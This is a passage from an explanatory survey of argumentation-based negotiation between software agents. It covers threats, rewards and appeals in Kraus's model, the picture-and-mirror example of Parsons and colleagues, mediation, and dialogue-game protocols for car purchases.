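| Threat | The sender can credibly harm a goal that matters more to the other agent than the one it is protecting | The same robot says that it will smash the other's camera lens. |

To find a threat, the agent looks for a strong desire of the other agent that it does not share. It prefers one that the other agent can't fulfil alone, since the damage will then be hard to repair. It then picks an action that would undo the desired result. To find a reward, it starts with desires that both agents share and picks the helpful action that is least burdensome for itself.

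Appeals come first because the sender gives up nothing by making them, although Kraus and colleagues expect them to have little immediate effect. Promises come next, before threats, because rewards encourage cooperation. Threats have the most immediate effect, but the sender may have to give up a lot to carry them out, and they lose their force if the sender never does. Kraus and colleagues cite experiments on human persuasion to support moving from weak arguments to strong ones, but call them inconclusive. They did not compare their order with any other.

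The sender should also consider what kind of agent it is dealing with. An agent with no memory of past encounters can't remember a promise or learn to fear a threat, but it may need a reminder of what it did before. An agent that works out all the consequences of its beliefs already knows its own interests. Both kinds of agent that Kraus and colleagues implemented work out these consequences, so under the program's own rules, neither is a suitable target for an appeal to self-interest.

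### How the receiver weighs a threat

The receiver first checks whether it can do what the sender asks. It then considers whether the action conflicts with its current goals and whether the argument is convincing. For example, an appeal to a past promise is convincing only if the receiver finds that promise in its records. The receiver refuses if there is a conflict and the argument is unconvincing, and accepts if there is no conflict and the argument is convincing. In all other cases, and whenever the argument is a threat or a promise, it calculates a score.

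For a threat, the score compares the receiver's plans under three outcomes:

score = [(S_r + q(S_t − S_r) + 1) / (S_c + 1) + 2 × (H_r + q(H_t − H_r) + 1) / (H_c + 1)] × (V_c + 1) / (V_r − q(V_r − V_t) + 1)

S is the number of steps in the receiver's plan, H is the number of those steps that need another agent's help, and V is the total value of the goals the receiver will achieve. Steps that need help count double because the receiver will have to persuade another agent. The subscript c means that the receiver complies, r that it refuses and nothing happens, and t that it refuses and the sender carries out the threat. The receiver uses the sender's record to estimate q, the chance that the sender will carry out the threat.

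Suppose a robot faces these prospects:

| | Comply | Refuse, and nothing happens | Refuse, and the threat is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in the plan | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Steps that need help | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Value of goals achieved | 40 | 50 | 20 |

If the sender has never carried out a threat, q is 0 and the score is 2.28. The score rises to 3.99 when q is 0.5 and to 8.13 when q is 1. The designer sets the score at which an agent gives in. If that threshold is 3, the score when complying makes no difference to the plan, this robot complies once the sender has carried out slightly more than a quarter of its threats.

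Kraus and colleagues found the form of these formulas by trial and error, so the exact numbers have no deeper justification. But the formula separates how much a threat would hurt from how likely it is to be carried out, and a threatened agent needs to know both.

### Two agents and four blocks

To show the system at work, Kraus and colleagues ran it in the Blocks World, a standard test setting in which programs move blocks around on a table. Agent 1 could move only blocks B and C, and Agent 2 only A and D. Each agent had desires for two successive periods, and neither could fulfil them without help. In the first period they agreed about where three of the blocks should go and disagreed only about B. In the second, they disagreed about A:

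| | Block B, first period | Block A, second period |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 wants | Position 2 | Position 6 (worth 25) |
| Agent 2 wants | Position 6 (worth 5) | Position 2 (worth 20), or position 6 if B is at position 5 (worth 16) |

For most of the first period, each request fitted the other agent's plans, so the agents needed no arguments. They got stuck on block B, which Agent 1 had put at position 2 and refused to move. Agent 2 then promised to move A to position 6 in the next period if Agent 1 moved B to position 6 now. Agent 1 found the promise convincing and moved B.

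At the start of the second period, Agent 2 moved A to position 2 instead, because it preferred that outcome most. It also rejected Agent 1's plain request to move the block to position 6. Agent 1 repeated the request with a reminder of the promise, and Agent 2 complied.

Both agents gained from the bargain. Agent 2 gained 5 points in the first period and lost 4 in the second, when it settled for 16 instead of 20. Agent 1 gave up its preferred place for B in return for an outcome worth 25. That place is worth 5 in the scenario and 15 in the account of Agent 1's decision, but the trade was worthwhile at either value.

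The run shows how an argument can link two deals that neither agent could have made separately. It also shows how much depends on the designer. Agent 2 first broke its promise, and when it weighed the reminder, its score included a bonus for its own reliability that its designer had set. Kraus and colleagues did not run a matching group of agents without arguments, and they left the comparison of different arguments to future work. The example therefore shows that the system works, but it doesn't measure how much arguing helps.

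### When a promise is a threat

In the language of Kraus and colleagues, promises and threats are both requests with a conditional statement attached, so whether one is a promise or a threat depends on what the receiver wants. In one of their examples, an agent asks to use another's printer and says it will break the printer if refused.

A threat can strengthen the other side's resistance if the sender misjudges what that side wants. In the pension dispute, suppose the company tells the union, "If you refuse to sign, we will close the plant on Fridays." The company means this as a threat, and it is one if the workers depend on five days' pay. But if they want shorter hours and can afford the loss, the company has offered them a reward for refusing.

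Sierra and colleagues gave each of the three kinds of persuasion its own locution, so their agents can threaten, reward and appeal as well as offer, request, accept, reject and withdraw. The receiver can tell from the locution what the sender intends, and a designer can write different rules for each type of message, such as forbidding threats or recording promised rewards. But the locution doesn't guarantee the effect, because a "reward" that the receiver dislikes gives it a reason to refuse.

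### Measuring the value of rewards

Ramchurn, Sierra and colleagues (2007), in *Negotiating using rewards*, made the comparison that was missing from the Blocks World run. They left out threats, because these tend to damage relationships and the sender may not carry them out, and appeals, because the agents would have to represent beliefs and goals in the same way. They focused on rewards, which suit agents that expect to meet again.

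In their example, a buyer wants a red car but offers too little. The seller promises at least 10 per cent off her yearly servicing if she takes a blue one at the asking price. They still have to negotiate the price of the servicing, but the promise limits what the seller can demand. The buyer could also have asked for the discount herself, using a separate locution called askreward. Each message creates commitments. An agent that offers a reward must honour the present deal if the other accepts it, and must deliver the reward once the deal is done. An agent that accepts a deal with an askreward attached commits itself to providing the reward. A new offer cancels the commitments attached to the last one.

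To decide whether to offer a reward or ask for one, an agent measures how much it is giving away:

concession = (best possible utility − utility of the offer) / (best possible utility − worst possible utility)

The agent calculates this separately for the issues that matter more to itself and those that matter more to the other side, then adds the two results. If the sum is above 1, the agent is conceding more than the other side, so it asks for a reward. If the sum is below 1, it is conceding less, so it offers one. If the sum is exactly 1, it makes a plain offer. The reward compensates for the imbalance by reversing the pattern of concessions in the next negotiation. Each agent also has a target for the two deals together, and it won't promise a reward that would prevent it from meeting that target.

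The experiments involved pairs of agents that negotiated twice over four issues, two of which mattered more to each side. The second negotiation took place only if the first succeeded, and delay reduced the value of any deal. Some agents used ordinary tactics such as conceding by the clock or imitating the opponent. Others used the same tactics to choose an offer and then worked out a reward to go with it. A third design, the reward-based tactic, chose the offer and the reward together, looking for the combination that would appeal most to the other side at a given value to itself. Ramchurn and colleagues tested populations of 80 agents, with each agent meeting another 50 times, and averaged the results over 15 repetitions:

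| Population | Offers per agreement | Share of negotiations that succeeded | Joint utility per agreement | Joint utility, counting failures as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tactics | 547 | 0.87 | 1.84 | 1.60 |
| Ordinary tactics with rewards added | 58 | 0.99 | 1.90 | 1.88 |
| Half with rewards added, half reward-based | 56 | 1.00 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Reward-based tactic | 26 | 1.00 | 2.02 | 2.02 |

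The reward-based agents needed 21 times fewer offers than the ordinary ones. Ramchurn and colleagues also report a 26 per cent improvement in the utility of the agents' deals, but that figure, from the last column, includes failed negotiations. Among agreements alone, the gain is about 10 per cent. The rest comes from the reward-based agents reaching agreement every time, whereas ordinary agents failed in 13 per cent of cases. In the mixed population, both types earned about 0.96 per encounter, so the ordinary agents could not exploit the reward-based ones.

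Rewards save time by making the first deal more attractive and by narrowing the range that the agents still have to search in the second. Their value depends on the second negotiation being soon enough and important enough to bargain with. When the researchers lengthened the gap between the two negotiations beyond three seconds, a long time for these agents, the number of offers rose sharply and the agents reached more agreements without rewards. High targets had a similar effect, because an agent that needs a high total from both deals can't concede much in either. If only one agent had a high target, it gained at the other's expense, and if both did, more negotiations failed.

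The experiment's rules limit how much credit the arguments deserve. The agents could not negotiate both deals at once, so rewards were the only way to trade a gain now for a gain later. If the agreement space had covered all eight issues, the agents could have made the same trades with ordinary offers. The rewards in this experiment are closer to partial offers about the future than to reasons, and the results provide little evidence about whether explanations or appeals would help.

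### Why believe it?

Ramchurn and colleagues assumed that agents keep their promises. Without that assumption, a promise has the same problem as a threat, because the sender may have no reason to follow through once the other agent has chosen. For example, agent 2 already had what it wanted when the time came to move block A.

The camera lens on Mars shows that a robot may have no reason to carry out its threat once the target refuses. Suppose the other robot's help is worth 10 to the robot making the threat, and smashing the lens would damage its fingers, a loss of 2. Kraus and colleagues suggest that the target should believe a threat if the sender values the help more than what it would lose by carrying the threat out, so this threat is credible by their test. But after a refusal, the sender gets no help either way, and it loses 2 if it smashes the lens and nothing if it doesn't. A target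 that expects the sender to act in its own interest will therefore refuse.

Game theorists have formalized this objection. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed that a solution to a game should not rest on threats that a player would have no reason to carry out when the time came. Solutions that pass this test are called subgame perfect equilibria. Kraus and colleagues discuss the idea and describe two situations where a threat can still work.

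An agent can arrange the punishment in advance so that it follows without any further decision. Kraus and colleagues call this a bounded threat and treat it as always credible, provided the target knows about the arrangement. An agent may also care about its reputation. If smashing the lens makes the next robot 30 percentage points more likely to grant a request worth 10, the sender's expected gain is 3, which exceeds the 2 it loses by smashing the lens. Reputation helps only if agents meet repeatedly and remember, or hear about, what happened before. To build a reputation for carrying out threats, an agent must occasionally do harm that benefits nobody at the time.

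The company's warning about layoffs is credible for a different reason. If higher wages really make some jobs unprofitable, the company will want to cut those jobs after granting the rise, so the union doesn't need to trust its word. In the version that Kraus and colleagues work through, the union prefers protecting jobs to raising wages, so it drops its demand, though it may still want the increase. If it cared more about wages, it would keep demanding the rise whether or not it believed the company.

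Even a threat that the other side believes can produce a bad agreement. The buyer in the credit check would turn down £150 on day 8, which is worth 0.38 to it, because walking away is worth 0.5. Suppose the seller threatens to take no more orders, which lowers the buyer's value for walking away to 0.3. The buyer now signs and gets 0.38 instead of the 0.5 it could have had before the threat. The threat made the alternative worse without improving the contract, so a high rate of agreement is poor evidence that arguing has helped both sides. A promise of half price on the next check, by contrast, adds something to the deal itself.

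*Formal Handling of Threats and Rewards in a Negotiation Dialogue* (Amgoud and Prade, 2006) distinguishes threats and rewards, which can constrain an agent's future behaviour, from explanatory arguments, which give it reasons to believe something. The buyer can doubt that the seller will stop taking orders, but it can't refute the threat by showing that day 8 is too late, because the seller didn't claim in the threat that day 8 was soon enough. If the seller argues instead that the customer's office is closed until day 9, the buyer has a premise it can check and, if it has contrary evidence, attack.

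## Two agents who need each other's tools: building and attacking arguments

An agent can attack a premise only if it can tell the premises of an argument apart from the conclusion. Parsons, Sierra and Jennings, in *Agents that Reason and Negotiate by Arguing*, gave software agents arguments in this form in 1998. Their example has two home-improvement agents, one with a picture to hang and the other with a mirror:

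| | Picture agent (a) | Mirror agent (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Intends to | Hang a picture | Hang a mirror |
| Has | Picture, hammer, screw, screwdriver | Mirror, nail |
| Knows how to hang a picture with | Hammer and nail | (no method) |
| Knows how to hang a mirror with | Screw and screwdriver | Hammer and nail |

The picture agent also believes that the mirror agent has a nail. There is only one nail, and both agents plan to use it. The mirror agent doesn't have the hammer its plan requires.

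### Eight offers, eight refusals

Suppose first that the agents can exchange only offers. The picture agent has three tools to trade, so it can offer eight bundles for the nail, from nothing to all three tools. The mirror agent turns down every one, because the only way it knows to hang a mirror uses the nail. If the mirror agent asks for the hammer, the picture agent refuses, because the only way it knows to hang a picture uses the hammer.

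One of the rejected bundles would have solved both problems. With the screw and the screwdriver, the mirror agent could hang its mirror, and the picture agent would get the nail and keep its hammer. The deal is in the agreement space, and the picture agent may well propose it. But the mirror agent sees no use for the screw and screwdriver because it doesn't know that a screw can hold a mirror. Further offers won't change that.

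The picture agent has the missing knowledge but doesn't know that it matters, because a bare refusal doesn't mention the mirror. Van Veenen and Prakken argue in *A Protocol for Arguing about Rejections in Negotiation* that agents should be able to dispute each other's reasons for rejecting an offer, because some of those reasons will be flawed. The mirror agent's reason is flawed because it assumes that only a nail will do.

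### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Parsons and colleagues build their agents on the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, a common design that uses three of the attitudes in the model of Kraus and colleagues. Beliefs, desires and intentions each have a unit with its own logic, and a fourth unit handles messages. Bridge rules carry conclusions from one unit to another. For example, if an agent intends that another agent give it something, a bridge rule puts a request in the message unit.

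Bridge rules also decide how the three attitudes constrain one another. The two agents here are "strong realists": whatever an agent intends it also desires, and whatever it desires it also believes. A designer could choose a looser arrangement, such as "weak realism", which only stops an agent from desiring or intending something when it believes or desires the opposite. With weak realism, the picture agent could not have built the argument that settles the dispute.

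Six further rules do most of the work in the example:

| Rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Reduction | If an agent knows only one way to achieve an aim, it intends to get everything that way requires. |
| Unique choice | If it knows several ways, it intends only one of them. |
| Parsimony | If it does not intend an end, it does not intend the means to that end. |
| Unicity | If it gives something away, it no longer has it. |
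| Benevolence | If another agent asks for something that it does not intend to use, it gives it away. |
| Trust | If another agent tells it something, it believes it. |

### A conclusion and its grounds

In this model, an argument is a pair (φ, P), where φ is the conclusion and P is its grounds. The grounds are a list of steps, each either something the agent already holds or a deduction from earlier steps, and the last step yields the conclusion. Parsons and colleagues include the whole proof and name the rules it uses, because two agents may reason by different rules and the receiver might not be able to reconstruct missing steps. Other logics of argument often list only the premises and assume that anyone can reconstruct the proof.

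An argument of this kind suggests that its conclusion is true without guaranteeing it, so an agent can have arguments both for and against the same claim. One argument can attack another in two ways:

- It **rebuts** the other if it attacks the conclusion. "Give me the nail, because I need it for my picture" meets the rebuttal "I intend to keep it, because I need it for my mirror."
- It **undercuts** the other if it attacks a premise or an intermediate step. The same request meets the undercutting reply "I used my last nail yesterday."

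In ordinary logic, a statement attacks its own negation. This is too simple for agents with separate minds. If one agent believes that the paint is dry and another believes that it is wet, they disagree, but neither is in the other's way. Parsons and colleagues recognise a conflict between two agents only when an intention is involved:

I_i(φ) attacks I_j(¬φ)

I_i(M_j(φ)) attacks M_j(¬φ)

Here I_i(φ) means that agent i intends φ, and M_j stands for any of agent j's beliefs, desires or intentions. The first line covers opposite intentions, as in their example where Carles intends to be Prime Minister and Simon intends that Carles should not be. The second line covers an attempt to change another agent's mind, as when Kate intends Simon to believe that God exists and Simon believes that God does not exist.

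### Three messages

When the agents can give reasons, they need only three messages to reach a solution. The picture agent starts by looking for a way to hang its picture, finds that it needs a nail, and builds the argument (I_a(Give(b, a, nail)), P_a). In slightly simplified form, the grounds P_a are:

| Step | Formula | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I_a(Can(a, hang picture)) | Its own intention |
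| 2 | I_a(Have(a, nail)) | Step 1 and reduction, since it knows only one way to hang a picture |
| 3 | Give(b, a, nail) → Have(a, nail) | Its belief that b has a nail |
| 4 | I_a(Give(b, a, nail)) | Steps 2 and 3 and reduction |

It finds nothing to say against this argument, so it sends the request along with the grounds. The mirror agent then builds an argument of its own:

| Step | Formula | Source |
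|---|---|---|
| 1 | I_b(Can(b, hang mirror)) | Its own intention |
| 2 | I_b(Have(b, nail)) | Step 1 and reduction, since it knows only one way to hang a mirror |
| 3 | I_b(¬Give(b, a, nail)) | Step 2 and unicity |

The conclusion is the opposite of the picture agent's, so this argument rebuts the request. The mirror agent sends it back as a critique, and the picture agent learns for the first time that there is a mirror to hang. It can now use what it knows about screws:

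| Step | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a does not intend to hang a mirror | Its own intentions |
| 2 | a does not intend to have the screw or the screwdriver | Step 1 and parsimony |
| 3 | If b asks for them, a will give them to b | Step 2 and benevolence |
| 4 | b can then hang the mirror | Step 3 and a's method for hanging mirrors |
| 5 | b does not need to have the nail | Step 4 |

This argument undercuts the refusal at step 2, where the mirror agent concluded that it must have the nail. The mirror agent trusts what it hears, so it adds the new method to its beliefs. The reduction rule applied only while the agent knew a single way to hang a mirror. It now knows two, so step 2 no longer follows, and neither does the refusal. The agent gives up the nail and asks for the screw and the screwdriver, and both agents reach their goals.

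A new belief has changed how the mirror agent ranks the offers but not its underlying aim, as with the software update in the ten-hour case.

The parsimony rule is too strong as Parsons and colleagues state it. The picture agent learns from the refusal that a hammer and a nail are enough to hang a mirror. Since it doesn't intend to hang a mirror, the rule implies that it doesn't intend to have a nail, which contradicts step 2 of its own request. A better rule would apply only if the agent didn't need the nail for anything else. Parsons and colleagues call their theory of planning naive and invite readers to substitute their own.

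### Which arguments survive

To decide how seriously to take an argument, an agent sorts it into one of five classes. Each class is contained in the one before it, and an agent treats a proposal according to the highest class it reaches:

| Class | Arguments in it | Response to a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | All arguments the agent can build | Look for a completely new proposal |
| A2 | Those whose steps do not contradict one another | Look for another way to meet the sender's aim |
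| A3 | Those that no argument rebuts | The same as for A2 |
| A4 | Those that no argument undercuts | Accept |
| A5 | Those that rest on logic alone | Accept |

The request starts in class A4. When the refusal arrives, the two arguments rebut each other, and since both are consistent, both end up in A2. The classes therefore can't rank one above the other. Parsons and colleagues suppose that the mirror agent will probably prefer its own argument "by some utility analysis", because that argument lets it hang its mirror, but they don't specify the analysis.

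The third message breaks the deadlock. Neither agent can attack it, so it goes into A4. The mirror agent can no longer build its refusal, and the request returns to A4 as well.

Prakken (1998), in *A Model of Negotiation as Argumentation*, objected that the formalism does not capture this last step, which logicians call reinstatement. An argument is reinstated when another argument defeats its attacker. The five classes depend on whether an attacker exists, not on whether another argument defeats it. The request recovers here only because the refusal disappears altogether.

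Suppose instead that the mirror agent keeps the nail because a neighbour said that the shops had run out, and the picture agent replies that this neighbour is usually wrong. The mirror agent still remembers the remark and can build its refusal from it, so the request stays in A2 even though the only objection to it is now weak. Later models deal with this by representing the attacks as an abstract graph, in which an argument becomes acceptable again once others defeat all its attackers.

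### Accept unless you can object

The dialogue ends because Parsons and colleagues assume that an agent accepts a proposal unless it can build an argument against it. Wanting to keep a tool is not grounds for refusal unless the agent has a plan that giving up the tool would disrupt.

This rule suits agents that work for the same owner, or that care about each other's success, because a tool doesn't lie idle while another agent needs it. *Optimal Outcomes of Negotiations over Resources* (Endriss, 2003) gives a theorem that supports the rule in simple cases. Suppose each item is worth 1 to an agent that needs it and 0 to one that doesn't, and the value of a collection is the sum of the values of its items. Agents can then reach the highest possible total value by handing over one item at a time, without payment.

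This theorem doesn't cover the picture and mirror example, because the value of a tool there depends on what else the agent has. A screw is useless to the mirror agent without a screwdriver, and both are useless if it doesn't know how to use them to hang the mirror. The mirror agent would keep the nail under the simple rule of giving away only what it doesn't need, but the third message succeeds because it changes what that agent needs.

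The rule is much less attractive to self-interested agents, which, as Rahwan and colleagues point out, may refuse to give anything away without getting something in return. The rule protects an agent's current plans but doesn't account for what its property might be traded for later. If the mirror agent had ten nails and one mirror, another agent could ask for nine of the nails, and the mirror agent would have no plan to cite against the request. If a third agent offered a hammer for nails the next day, the mirror agent would have none to spare.

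A better-informed agent can do more damage. Suppose the wall is brick, so a screw won't hold without a drill and a plug, and only the picture agent knows this. If it sends the same third message as before, the mirror agent believes it, finds no counterargument, hands over the nail and is left with a mirror it can't hang. The mirror agent places this argument in A4, just like the honest one. An argument's class depends on what the receiver can say against it, so an agent that knows less will find more arguments acceptable.

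The picture agent can also gain by staying silent. If it knows that its screw would hold the picture too, it doesn't need the nail, but the mirror agent can't raise that objection unless it knows the screw would work. An agent that wants to keep a tool can instead evade the rule by inventing a plan that requires it, since other agents can't directly inspect its intentions.

Computing time is also a problem, because an agent that follows the rule must establish that it has no objection. In full first-order logic, which can express statements about all objects of a kind, a program may search forever for an argument that doesn't exist. In propositional logic, which lacks such statements, the search always ends but can take very long. Parsons and colleagues note that the search becomes fast if agents use only simple if-then rules known as Horn clauses. The time needed to find a rebuttal then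 grows only in proportion to the number of propositions. An agent that uses a richer logic and stops at a deadline may accept a deal it would have refused given more time.

Designers can reduce these risks without giving up arguments. They could limit the trust rule to claims that an agent can check, or have the mirror agent hand over the nail only when it receives the screw and the screwdriver. Parsons and colleagues criticise earlier models for assuming that agents cooperate. Their own general framework doesn't require cooperation, since a designer can replace any of the rules, but their worked example depends on benevolence and trust. They left an implementation for future work, along with strategies that draw on past encounters, so they had no measurements to support their suggestion that explanations lead to faster agreement. Rahwan and colleagues later included whether agents can bluff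 in their list of open research questions.

### How much to reveal

Giving a reason, even an honest one, can weaken an agent's bargaining position. When the mirror agent explains its refusal, it reveals that its plan needs a hammer, which only the picture agent has. A less benevolent picture agent could use this to drive a harder bargain.

Fariba Sadri, Francesca Toni and Paolo Torroni studied similar problems with agents that reveal less. Torroni, Mello and colleagues describe the setting in *A logic-based approach to modeling interaction among computees*. Each agent has a plan and a list of the resources it still lacks, and the group must reallocate resources until every list is empty. In the simplest version, an agent asks another for one resource at a time. The other agent agrees if it has the resource and doesn't need it, and otherwise refuses without giving a reason.

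Rahwan and colleagues describe a fuller version in which an owner that needs the resource will still give it up if the other agent supplies an acceptable alternative plan and promises whatever that plan requires. The agents exchange plans but don't argue about beliefs. The mirror agent could also get its screw method this way, but it would have no proof to examine.

The 2001 paper *Dialogues for Negotiation*, by Sadri, Toni and Torroni, classifies such dialogues by how the agent's list of missing resources changes. According to the reading notes *16, Dialogues for Negotiation* (2007), a dialogue is successful if the agent keeps its plan and crosses the requested item off its list. It is conditionally successful if the list changes in some other way, usually because the agent has adopted a new plan. It is unsuccessful if nothing changes.

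A new plan doesn't always bring an agent closer to its goal. If the mirror agent asks for the hammer and gets only the screw method, its list of missing tools grows from one to two. The researchers call an agent convergent if no dialogue leaves it with a longer list, and they proved a limit on how many dialogues a convergent agent needs to succeed. To keep the mirror agent's list from growing, the picture agent would have to supply the screw or the screwdriver along with the method.

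Sadri, Toni and Torroni, in *Minimally intrusive negotiating agents for resource sharing*, extended the approach to resources that agents can use at different times. The agents negotiate in stages and move to the next one only if the last has failed. Each stage improves the chance of a deal but requires the agents to disclose more. Two of their examples work well with a hammer and the hours of a day:

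| | Owner's position | Other agent's position | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1: flexible schedule | Has the hammer from 10:00 to 20:00, needs it for five hours and plans to use it from 11:00 to 16:00 | Needs it for five hours between 10:00 and 20:00 | The other agent asks for 10:00 to 15:00, and the owner moves its own work to 15:00. |
| Stage 2: blind deal | Has the hammer from 10:00 to 15:00 and needs it for five hours before 20:00 | Has it from 15:00 to 20:00 but must finish by 15:00 | The owner offers to swap its hours for those from 15:00 to 20:00. |

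The first case takes only a request and an acceptance. In the second, the owner can't just agree, because it would lose its only hours with the hammer. It proposes a swap without knowing whether the other agent has the hammer later in the day. If the other agent rejects the swap, the owner can propose another. Neither agent explains what it wants the hammer for.

Sadri and colleagues proved that stage 1 can settle any case between two agents in which the owner could free the requested hours by rearranging its own work. The agent that needs the hammer may have to ask for one period after another until it finds a suitable one, and the owner has to check its schedule each time. The agents therefore need extra messages and computation to preserve their privacy.

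These results show that agents can solve many resource problems with requests and swaps alone. But the two agents can't take turns with the nail, because both want to use it permanently. The mirror agent needs to learn another method, and it can't do that just by swapping resources.

### A mediator with a screwdriver

Even agents that explain everything will fail if neither has the knowledge they need. *Dispute Resolution Using Argumentation-Based Mediation* (Trescak, Sierra and colleagues, 2014) changes the example to create this problem. The picture agent has a hammer and a screw but no screwdriver, and it doesn't know that a screw can hold a mirror. A third agent, the mediator, has both the screwdriver and the knowledge.

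The mediator works in rounds:

1. Each agent may give the mediator information or offer it resources. An agent can hold back its more important resources for later rounds.
2. The mediator adds the new information to what it already knows, removes contradictions and tries to construct a solution.
3. If it finds no solution and the agents have told it nothing new, the mediation fails.
4. If it finds a solution, it proposes it to both agents. If both accept, the dispute is over.
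5. If only one agent rejects the solution, the two negotiate over changes to it. If both reject it, or if those talks fail, the mediator records the reasons and starts another round.

In the first round, the agents state only their goals, and the mediator finds no solution. In the second, they tell it which tools they have. The mediator then builds three arguments: the mirror agent should get the screw from the picture agent, it should get the screwdriver from the mediator, and the picture agent should get the nail from the mirror agent. The mirror agent can accept the third argument because it can now hang its mirror with the screw and screwdriver instead.

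Unlike PERSUADER, this mediator can contribute a tool of its own, which makes a solution possible when the two parties' resources are not enough. The agents can also give it information that they don't share with each other, although its proposals inevitably reveal some of it. For example, when the mediator tells the mirror agent where to get a screw, the mirror agent learns that the picture agent has one.

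Trescak and colleagues worked through only this case and didn't measure how often mediation succeeds. They also assumed that all three agents give terms the same meanings, which agents from different designers might not do. The other two agents believe whatever the mediator tells them, and the mediator gives away anything it owns. A mediator with an interest in the outcome could therefore mislead both agents as easily as the picture agent could mislead the mirror agent about the brick wall.

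## A purchase dialogue with public rules: who may say what

The picture agent and the mirror agent needed only three messages because they followed the same built-in rules. Each believed what the other told it and gave away anything it had no use for. Agents from competing firms can't count on each other to follow such rules, so they need a protocol that every designer can read in advance and that specifies what each message commits its sender to do.

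Researchers often write such protocols as dialogue games, an idea from the philosophy of argument that treats a conversation as a series of moves governed by rules. McBurney and Parsons (2002) point out that dialogue games, unlike the games in game theory, don't take account of payoffs for winning or losing. The rules determine which conversations are legal, and each agent must decide for itself which legal move is worth making.

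*A Dialogue Game Protocol for Agent Purchase Negotiations* (McBurney, van Eijk and colleagues, 2002) presents a game for buying expensive consumer goods such as cars. It lists five kinds of rule that a dialogue game needs: how a dialogue starts, which locutions exist, when an agent may or must use each one, which locutions commit the speaker, and how the dialogue ends. The concession protocol covers the same matters in four short rules because its agents can do very little.

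### Buying a car by the rules

In the game, buyers and sellers trade, while advisers, who may be biased, pass on information about what sellers offer. The buyer follows a model of shopping from marketing research. It first discards every car that fails a fixed requirement, such as enough seats for the family, whatever the discount. It then compares the remaining cars, and a low price can make up for a dull colour.

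Those two steps happen inside the buyer's program. The rest is conversation, for which the game provides eleven locutions:

| Stage | Locutions |
|---|---|
| Open | open_dialogue, enter_dialogue |
| Inform | seek_info, willing_to_sell |
| Negotiate | desire_to_buy, prefer, refuse_to_buy, refuse_to_sell |
| Confirm | agree_to_buy, agree_to_sell |
| Close | withdraw_dialogue |

Agents can move back and forth between stages, but they must exchange information before they negotiate, and negotiate before they confirm a purchase. Each locution has its own detailed rules. These are the ones for willing_to_sell:

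| Part of the rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Speaker | A seller, or an adviser reporting on a seller |
| Precondition | A buyer or adviser has sent the speaker a seek_info request, and every option named meets the condition in that request |
| Meaning | The named seller is willing to supply these options to any buyer in the audience |
| Required reply | None |
| Effect on the information store | For each option, the speaker's store gains an entry giving the audience, the seller and the option |
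| Effect on the commitment store | None |

An information store records what an agent has told others about the options. Only the audience of a message can see the entry it creates, so a seller can make an offer to one buyer without other agents seeing it. The commitment store in this game holds only promises to buy or sell. A willing_to_sell message adds nothing to it, so a seller can name a car and later decline to sell it, and the game needs no separate message for withdrawing an offer.

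A sale therefore takes two further messages. The buyer sends agree_to_buy, naming an option that somebody has announced to it, and the seller answers with agree_to_sell. Requiring the second message also protects a seller when an adviser wrongly reports that it has a car for £9,000, because the seller can withhold agreement.

### Twelve messages

The dialogue below is a shortened version of the worked example by McBurney and colleagues, with invented cars:

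| Step | Message | Why the rules allow it | Change in the stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The buyer opens a dialogue about cars. | Nobody has opened it yet. | None |
| 2 | Seller 1 and Seller 2 enter. | The dialogue is open to newcomers. | None |
| 3 | The buyer asks for cars at £12,000 or less. | A buyer and a seller are present. | None |
| 4 | Seller 1 names a hatchback at £8,000 and an estate car at £11,500. | The buyer asked, and both prices are within the limit. | Two entries in Seller 1's information store |
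| 5 | Seller 2 names a saloon at £9,500. | The same | One entry in Seller 2's information store |
| 6 | The buyer refuses all three. | It has not agreed to buy any of them. | None |
| 7 | The buyer says that it prefers the estate car to the other two. | Everyone in the audience has seen all three offers. | None |
| 8 | Seller 2 names an estate car with child locks at £11,200. | The request in step 3 still stands. | One more entry in Seller 2's information store |
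| 9 | The buyer agrees to buy that car. | Seller 2 has offered it to this buyer. | One entry in the buyer's commitment store |
| 10 | Seller 2 agrees to sell it. | The buyer agreed first. | One entry in Seller 2's commitment store |
| 11 | The buyer withdraws. | Any participant may leave at any time. | None. The dialogue closes, because no buyer is left. |

A proposal-only protocol would not allow step 7. From that step, Seller 2 learns what kind of car to look for, as it would from a critique, but not why the buyer wants that kind.

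The rules have a gap at step 9. An agreement to buy is irrevocable, but the seller has no deadline for answering it. Suppose Seller 2 replies with refuse_to_sell. No rule removes the entry from the buyer's commitment store or stops Seller 2 from sending agree_to_sell an hour later. If the buyer has bought Seller 1's car by then, it would own two cars. An expiry time on the buyer's promise would solve the problem.

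### Asking why

The game has no locutions for requesting, providing or challenging arguments, as Rahwan and colleagues note, so the buyer can't ask whether the child locks work or why it should care about them. McBurney's group assumed that participants take one another's statements at face value, and left arguments about preferences to later work.

The missing moves already existed. In 2000, Amgoud, Maudet and Parsons, in *Modelling dialogues using argumentation*, adapted a philosophical game for arguing about whether a claim is true. Its moves are as follows:

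| Move | What the speaker needs | Permitted replies | Effect on the speaker's commitment store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assert a claim | An acceptable argument for it | Accept it, assert the opposite, or challenge it | Gains the claim |
| Question whether a claim is true | Nothing | Assert the claim, assert the opposite, or ask another question | None |
| Challenge a claim | Nothing | Assert the premises that support it | None |
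| Accept a claim | An acceptable argument for it | Any move | Gains the claim |

An argument is acceptable to an agent if it survives the attacks that the agent can construct, or if other arguments defend it against them. Suppose Seller 2 asserts that the estate car is safe for small children, and the buyer challenges this. Seller 2 must then assert its premises, for example that the car has child locks and that any car with child locks is safe for small children. The buyer may accept both or dispute either. If the buyer knows that small children also need anchor points for their seats, it can deny the second premise.

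The commitment stores in this game hold claims instead of purchases. The philosopher Charles Hamblin, who introduced the device in 1970, stressed that a speaker need not believe its commitments. A commitment is closer to a duty, since an agent that has asserted a claim must defend it when challenged. Each agent reasons from its own beliefs and everything in both stores, so the buyer can use Seller 2's statements against it. Amgoud and colleagues left out the moves for retracting a claim, so a seller that discovers its mistake about the locks can't withdraw what it said.

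They showed that these four moves are enough for persuasion, inquiry and information-seeking, three of Walton and Krabbe's dialogue types. Negotiation needs more, because the agents must also be able to talk about intentions and to compromise. The two games therefore complement each other, but if a designer combined them, the commitment stores would have to keep claims separate from promises to sell.

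### What an outsider can check

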